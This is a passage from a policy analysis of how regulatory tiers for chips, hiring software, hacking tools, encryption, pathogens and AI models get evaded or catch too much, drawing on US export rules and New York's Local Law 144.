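Nvidia gave up much more processing power the second time. The A800 had as much as the A100, while the H20 had less than half as much. In that sense the 2023 rule worked, even though the H20 stayed under its limits. But the H20 had very fast memory, which helps to run a finished model and which neither the score nor the density measures. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China anyway, and in July the government said it would grant licences.

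The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed US export policy towards China in January but took memory into account. Officials now review exports case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and has memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. They apply a presumption of denial to chips that reach either limit.

Several conditions for this treatment discourage companies from building a chip to fit the line. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Shipments to China cannot exceed half of the shipments to US customers, so a chip made only for China has an allowance of zero. The applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment. These conditions apply only to exporters who need a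 licence, so a manufacturer can still avoid them by designing a weaker chip that falls below the 2023 cut-offs.

Biologists have met a similar problem with orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. Many of the altered proteins were still likely to work, and the screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught an average of about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so that figure depends on predictions of which ones would function. The study still shows why a test based on resemblance to known hazards needs regular attempts to defeat it, ideally by researchers who tell the software's makers before they publish.

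### Redescription: hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor calculates "impact ratios", which compare groups' selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

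The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, notes that the law originally covered most such tools and that the drafters narrowed it at a late stage.

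Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%. Because the score counts most, the law requires an audit. If the employer moves five points from references to the interview, the score and the interview tie at 40% and the law no longer applies, even though the employer uses the same software and rejects nearly the same people. The CV-screening tool in the table of example systems could therefore need an audit at one company and not at another.

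For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about six months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These numbers look very low, since surveys suggest that many employers use AI in hiring.

But a missing report doesn't prove evasion. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have emailed its notice to applicants or put the report on a page that the students did not find. It may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, because an employer that decides it is exempt does not have to inform anyone. The study calls this "null compliance", since researchers can count employers that comply but not those that break the law.

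Employers have a motive to stay out of the tier. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while an audit that reveals bias could help applicants win much more in a lawsuit. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common threshold for spotting possible discrimination. Either the tools were fairly balanced or employers with worse results didn't publish them.

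The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement in 2025 and found it ineffective. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This is better evidence of a problem than the missing web pages, though some of those cases may involve companies that were exempt. The city had relied mainly on complaints, but few applicants know how much weight an employer gives to a score.

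The EU's exemption for minor tasks creates a similar temptation, because a vendor could describe a ranking tool as one that merely prepares files for a human decision. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Ebers's criticism that providers largely certify their own compliance with the AI Act. But the EU has two advantages over New York. The vendor makes one classification for a product that many employers may use, so officials have fewer decisions to check. The vendor must also document its reasoning and register the system, which gives officials something to inspect. Neither safeguard helps if the vendor maintains that its product matches no listed use, because it then has nothing to register.

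New York could fix much of this by requiring every employer that uses software to score applicants to file a short statement, even if the employer believes its tool is exempt. Officials could then compare the statements with vendors' customer lists. More employers would have paperwork, but an employer that filed nothing could no longer claim it had judged itself exempt.

### Division: rented chips and shared training runs

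In the best-documented case of division, one company owns a chip and another uses it. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips could rent time on them in other countries. BIS had long treated rented computing capacity, like cloud software, as outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre operator in Malaysia could therefore lawfully buy chips and rent time on them to a company in China.

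Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese companies in this way. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that US officials also suspect it of diverting the chips themselves to China. The rule left a gap for renting, but diversion is smuggling, which better definitions cannot stop.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap with a rule in November 2026. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The licence requirement for chips applies if a data centre will supply more than 12 million points of total processing score to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in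 Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The limit applies to the combined score of "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Suppose an operator rents out 1,000 A100 chips in each of three cities. Each site has a total score of 4,992,000, well below the limit. If the sites are linked, their combined score is 14,976,000, which is above the limit.

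The rule also applies after chips are sold. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the operator needs a licence at that point. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS warns that it may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

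Operators can still divide their business. Morrison Foerster advises those with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company might also rent just under 12 million points from each of several unconnected operators, though training one model across unconnected sites is difficult. At that level, one operator's chips could perform 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers in about five months at full speed, or just over a year at 40% of full speed. The limit therefore slows the training of a large model more than it prevents it.

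Developers could also divide the training itself. Most compute rules now add up the stages of training within one company, and the Diffusion Rule tried to count the computation behind the teacher model when one model was distilled from another. Rules for adding up the work of separate companies are less settled. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights. A second company adds 2 × 10^24 operations, and a third adds 2 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but neither later company has reached the one-third mark that normally makes a modifier responsible for the model. It may not be clear who should notify the Commission.

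Counting every operation used to produce a model's weights, whoever paid for it, would close this gap. But a company can only add up the figures it knows, so lawmakers could require anyone who passes on a model's weights to pass on the running total too, much as anyone who transfers a small amount of a listed toxin must record the transfer. This would help with companies that keep records, but not with anonymous users who modify open-weight models.

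### What the remedies cost in legal certainty

Using several measurements makes it harder to redesign a product to avoid a tier only if each measurement alone can put the product in that tier. The 2022 chip rule had two measurements, but a chip had to meet both, so designers could avoid the rule by making a chip that missed either one. The 2023 rule left them fewer ways to avoid it. With several measurements, companies can still predict whether a product falls in the tier because the numbers are public, but the calculations are harder. Some commenters told BIS that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule, and that smaller firms would either break it by accident or give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that so few people could understand the rule but simplified the calculations anyway. The missile regime's approach to trade-offs would also make it harder to redesign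 AI models to avoid a tier.

A definition based on what a product does can be harder to evade and easier to apply. A New York law covering any software that ranks or scores applicants would save employers from having to work out which factor weighs most, but it would also cover tools that hardly affect the decision. Definitions based on purpose are weaker. The 2023 chip rule exempted chips scoring below 4,800 if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centres, so sellers had a reason to advertise their chips for other uses.

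The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with part of this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Under its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), factories that make or package certain advanced chips must presume that the chips belong in the strictest tier and are meant for data centres, unless they can show otherwise in one of the approved ways. In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of approved ways to do this for chips by designers from some countries. A presumption is clear, but an honest designer has to prove its case and may lose time doing so.

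Catch-all clauses can cover products that nobody foresaw, but they leave companies less certain about what is covered. The 2022 rule applied to anything elsewhere on the control list that matched the performance of the listed chips and computers. Exporters complained that they might have to check huge numbers of products, and one commenter estimated that tens of millions of items were affected. BIS replaced the clause with additions to nine named entries. It kept the clause that depends on an exporter's knowledge, because that clause limits the inquiry to the customer, but the 2023 rule gave exporters five more warning signs to look for.

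Anti-avoidance rules apply to an arrangement based on what it achieves rather than its form. Some are quite specific. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is located. This prevents the parent from buying them through an office abroad. An exporter can usually find out where a parent company is based.

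Ownership is harder to trace when it is shared. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on certain listed companies to any business in which they held at least half the shares, counting the shares of different listed owners together. Exporters would have had to investigate the ownership of every customer. BIS suspended the rule that November, during a trade truce with China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension runs until November 9, 2026, unless BIS extends it. Even if a rule is precisely worded, companies will struggle to plan around it when officials suspend and restore it during trade negotiations.

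Tax law has a more general version. US courts can disregard a transaction that has no substantial purpose apart from saving tax, or that does not meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from its tax effects. An AI law could similarly treat several training runs as one if the developer had no good technical or business reason to separate them. This would cover workarounds the drafters did not foresee. But developers often have real reasons to train in stages or work with partners, and they could not be sure in advance that officials would accept those reasons. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by giving binding answers before training begins, which is practical when only a few companies train models near the threshold.

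Regulators writing new anti-avoidance rules must also decide how to treat arrangements that companies have already made. Data centres that served Chinese companies above the limit before the November 2026 rule have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster finds that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. Yet long notice helps companies that want to avoid a rule. When a commenter suggested longer delays before such rules take effect, BIS replied that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts.

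Reporting duties for products just below a cut-off cause less uncertainty. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could send a chip in the milder tier to China without a licence if it notified BIS first. Officials then had 25 days to object. This let them see which chips were clustering below the main cut-off and decide whether any were a concern.

The H20 shows how such a duty can fail. Nvidia gave the chip a score 32 points below the level at which notification could begin, so it avoided the reporting tier too. It had a reason to do so, because notifying officials gave them a chance to block the sale. For AI models, a reporting duty would work better if the notice itself could not stop a release. A law with a main threshold of 10^26 operations could require a one-page notice for any model above 5 × 10^25, which would include the frontier model in the table of example systems. Officials would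 need a separate power to move a model that worried them into the higher tier. Developers would still have some reason to avoid officials' attention, but much less than if every notice started a 25-day wait for permission.

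## Keeping tiers from catching too much

Many of the measures that stop evasion, such as catch-all clauses and definitions based on what a product does, also make a tier broader. Often this only adds paperwork for people who pose no danger. It does more harm when the tier burdens people whose work makes everyone safer, as happened with controls on hacking tools, encryption and dangerous pathogens.

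### Hacking tools that defenders also use

During the Arab Spring, activists found that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), Britain and France responded by negotiating a new entry on the Wassenaar control list in 2013. The entry defines "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections that also does at least one of two things: it takes or changes data, or it changes a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside.

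The entry controlled tools for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it. It did not control intrusion software itself, so researchers could still exchange samples of malicious code.

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security* that the drafters had confused a technique, changing the path of running programs, with one of its uses. Antivirus programs and operating systems also use this technique, and engineers fix security flaws with Detours, a Microsoft software library that does the same. Exclusion notes exempted debuggers and a few other kinds of product, but not most security tools.

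The US draft rule of May 2015 went further. According to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), companies would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada. The draft covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to look for weaknesses in their own networks, and "proprietary research" on software flaws and how to exploit them. Officials would normally have refused licences for products that supported attacks on previously unknown flaws.

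The computer scientist Bratus (2015) told the government that the draft would cover several kinds of defensive tool.

| Tool | How defenders use it | Why the draft could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware sandbox | To run captured malicious code safely and study it | It communicates with intrusion software |
| Delivery software for a ransomware rescue tool | To break into the ransomware and recover the victim's files | The rescue tool is itself intrusion software |
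| Automatic exploit generator | To prove that a flaw is dangerous enough to fix | It generates intrusion software |
| Deliberately flawed practice software | To train and test security students | It communicates with the students' attacks |

Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign, and US law treats giving controlled know-how to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so he might have needed licences to discuss unpublished research with them. Officials replied that the rule would control information needed to build a reliable attack, but not information about finding a flaw. But software companies give priority to flaws that attackers can exploit despite existing protections, so a useful report often contains both kinds of information.

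Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) disputed that the controls were so broad, and argued that they did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. The digital rights group EFF (2015) thought the US draft could cover vulnerability reporting but that Britain's version of the same entry did not. Some of the excess breadth therefore came from US drafting, although the shared definition made it possible.

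The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments and dropped the draft. US negotiators failed to get the Wassenaar text narrowed in 2016 but succeeded in 2017. The revised entry covers tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of any tool that communicates with it. It also exempts products that only provide basic software updates, and know-how shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

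The US controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made final changes that May. BIS expected about 170 extra licence applications a year, costing exporters $2,520 in total. That figure covers only the time spent filling in forms, at about half an hour each. It excludes the cost of working out whether a product needs a licence, which could be much higher, given that BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) answers 34 questions about the rule.

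### Encryption that was already available abroad

In the 1990s, United States export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could easily export a product only if its keys, the secret numbers that lock and unlock messages, were short. For much of the decade the usual limit was 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A hundred computers that each tried a million keys a second would test them all in about three hours. Testing every 128-bit key would take the same computers about 10^23 years. Netscape therefore offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to most foreigners.

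The limit was precise and easy to check, but it controlled something foreigners could already get. Programmers abroad knew the mathematics and could write their own encryption software. PGP, a strong encryption program by the American Phil Zimmermann, had spread overseas. Bratus and colleagues recall that the FBI investigated Zimmermann from 1993 to 1996 for exporting munitions without a licence. The limit gave foreign customers a reason to buy from other suppliers and left those who stayed with American products less protected from criminals.

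In January 2000 the government let companies export encryption with keys of any length to most non-government customers after a one-time review. But some software kept supporting the old, weak export-grade keys, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on them. A weaker AI model made to satisfy an export limit could likewise stay in use long after the limit is lifted.

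### Pathogen research that cost more

The select agent rules also apply to scientists developing vaccines and treatments. Dias and colleagues studied publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002 that tightened the rules. Morse (2015) reports their figures in *Pathogen Security*, including those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium used for comparison.

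| Research subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. After dividing by the rise for *Klebsiella*, the remaining increase is 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

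Even these adjusted figures may exaggerate the effect of the laws. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not account for changes in the kind of research, or for the cost of laboratory animals and high-containment work. Government funding also rose sharply after the anthrax letters of 2001. A sudden increase can itself reduce the number of papers per dollar, because laboratories need time to build facilities and train staff. Morse worked for CDC, which helps run the programme, but these are reasonable objections to a before-and-after comparison with only one unregulated organism.

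The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose, and more institutions took part. New scientists entered the field, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In interviews with Dias and colleagues, researchers said the rules had slowed the sharing of samples, especially with foreigners, but had not ended their partnerships.

In separate surveys in 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. Part of the burden arose because, before Tier 1, the same security rules applied to all select agents.

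### Testing AI models for biological dangers

Export rules may be making AI safety tests harder. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that testers try to get a model to describe, for example, how to make a toxin. If the answer contains controlled information, an American tester may need a licence to show it to a Canadian colleague in the same office. The exemption for published information may not help, because test results are usually confidential and a model can combine public facts into something new.

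A licence can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish testing in weeks, so they can delay the model, use only American testers or test less thoroughly. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign, so a team of only Americans could miss a danger.

The burden depends on which rules apply. Commerce Department rules require no licence for sharing some biological know-how with people from 43 countries, including most US allies. State Department rules cover organisms designed or modified for military use and are much stricter. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation covering such tests, so at least one large developer considers the problem serious. But Bloomfield and colleagues do not estimate how many tests the rules have delayed or weakened.

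They also see a benefit in the export controls, which give companies a reason to test models carefully before release, provided the tests themselves are legal. A developer could be responsible for an illegal export if its released model gives controlled information to foreign users.

### Where AI tiers could catch too much

Legal definitions of AI are often broad. The EU's AI Act covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The spam filter in the table of example systems probably fits that description. This does little harm, because most of the Act's duties apply only to systems that meet a further condition, such as having a listed use, and the filter does not. A broad definition becomes a serious problem when the law attaches heavy duties directly to it, or when the further condition is just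 as broad. The intrusion software entry had the second problem, because its further condition covered anything designed to communicate with a very broad class of software.

Duties with a fixed cost burden small companies most. A $500,000 annual audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $5 billion, but 10% at one that earns $5 million. The FRONTIER Act's size tests avoid this by reserving audits for large developers. If a small company's model is dangerous, the regulator could pay for the audit instead of exempting the company.

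Open-weight developers cannot monitor or cut off people who have downloaded a model, so a law that requires continuous monitoring of all users would in effect ban open-weight models, even harmless ones. The developer of the small open-weight model in the table could still test it for dangerous cyber skills before release.

Even a tier with only two members can be too broad. The June 2026 licence order to Anthropic was aimed at foreign users, but it cut off everyone, including security teams that could have used the models to find and fix flaws. Two weeks later, according to Mayer Brown, US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure regained access to one model as trusted partners. On the same day, another developer said it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

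Developers of the most capable models could prepare for such orders by building controls that restrict access by user or function. Officials could then block the dangerous use and leave the rest available, though checking users' identities would cost money and reduce their privacy.

### When overbreadth is worth its cost

Regulators are justified in drawing a tier somewhat too broadly when one missed system could start a pandemic, because missing it would do more harm than overregulating others. The people they regulate may accept this too. In a survey Morse cites, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate select agents.

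BIS also defended some overly broad coverage in 2022. Companies that share hacking tools with foreign researchers must sometimes check whether those researchers work for a government. A company warned that this would discourage cooperation with people who are paid to report flaws. BIS kept the check because certain governments could otherwise get the tools through individuals. That seems reasonable, since BIS had already narrowed the rule a great deal.

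But the calculation changes when the tier restricts defenders. Suppose a control on hacking tools prevents 10 attacks a year but delays repairs that would have prevented 12. The control then makes the public less safe, no matter how severe each attack is. Regulators should therefore count both lost protection and paperwork as part of the harm from a false alarm.

The argument also fails when a broad control does not reduce misses, as with the encryption limits of the late 1990s.

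### Ways to narrow a tier

Exclusion notes are the simplest remedy. They work well for a stable and familiar group of products, such as computers built into hospital scanners, but they worked badly for security software because defenders kept inventing tools that were not on the list. Bratus and colleagues proposed replacing the definition with one that covered software that secretly sends people's data out of a computer or network without permission. This definition is closer to the spying that worried the drafters, but it would miss an attack that destroys files without sending them anywhere.

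Exemptions for research and defence depend on what people are doing, so they can cover tools that nobody has invented yet, but their limits are harder to define. Some companies complained that the 2017 exemptions did not clearly cover sharing information to prevent future attacks rather than to fix a particular flaw. BIS thought much of this work was already outside the controls and promised more guidance, but did not change the text.

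An exemption also needs a test that an attacker cannot pass just by claiming to be a researcher. The US rule on hacking tools has a good one. Its main licence exception does not apply if exporters know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. An AI rule could use the same test. For example, using a model to search a hospital's network for flaws is defensive work if the hospital has agreed to it. An AI company with millions of users could not check every request, but it could ask for proof of permission before unlocking the most powerful functions.

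Exemptions can create new ways around a tier. BIS noticed that an exporter could add encryption to a hacking tool and use the licence exception for encryption instead, which had no condition about the owner's permission. BIS closed this gap in 2022 by adding the same condition to that exception.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exemption for approved organisations that run biological tests on AI models. These organisations would have to screen staff, accept foreign testers only from low-risk countries, keep records that officials can inspect, and undergo regular audits. These conditions would suit large AI companies but might exclude a university group. Officials could help smaller groups by approving a shared testing centre. They should also state clearly that testing a model does not count as helping to develop a weapon, which would take almost no resources.

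Lighter duties in the lowest tier, such as a short notice that cannot delay a release, are useful when regulators are unsure whether a system is dangerous. But even these duties become a burden if they cover ordinary software, so the lowest tier needs a clear lower limit.

Licences for trusted users work best when many of the likely users are defenders. The US rule on hacking tools lets companies supply banks, insurers and hospitals in many higher-risk countries without a separate licence. An AI regulator could do the same for organisations that protect power grids or design vaccines. It should publish the criteria and let small organisations apply, because a privately chosen list would favour companies that officials already know.

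Finally, every tier needs a way to remove items, because exemptions cannot fix a control that no longer serves a purpose. Removal can be very hard even when officials have the legal power to do it. Wells and colleagues cite US drug schedules, where moving a drug to a lower class can require evidence from large clinical trials. An AI regulator could let anyone affected request a review by showing that an equivalent system is freely available or that new safeguards have reduced the danger. The regulator would have to answer within a fixed period, such as 90 days, and publish its reasons.

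However, regulators should not automatically remove a system from a tier because it is freely available. Free availability undermines an export licence but not a duty to test. A regulator could stop requiring licences for systems equivalent to the small open-weight model and still require developers to test the next version before publishing it.
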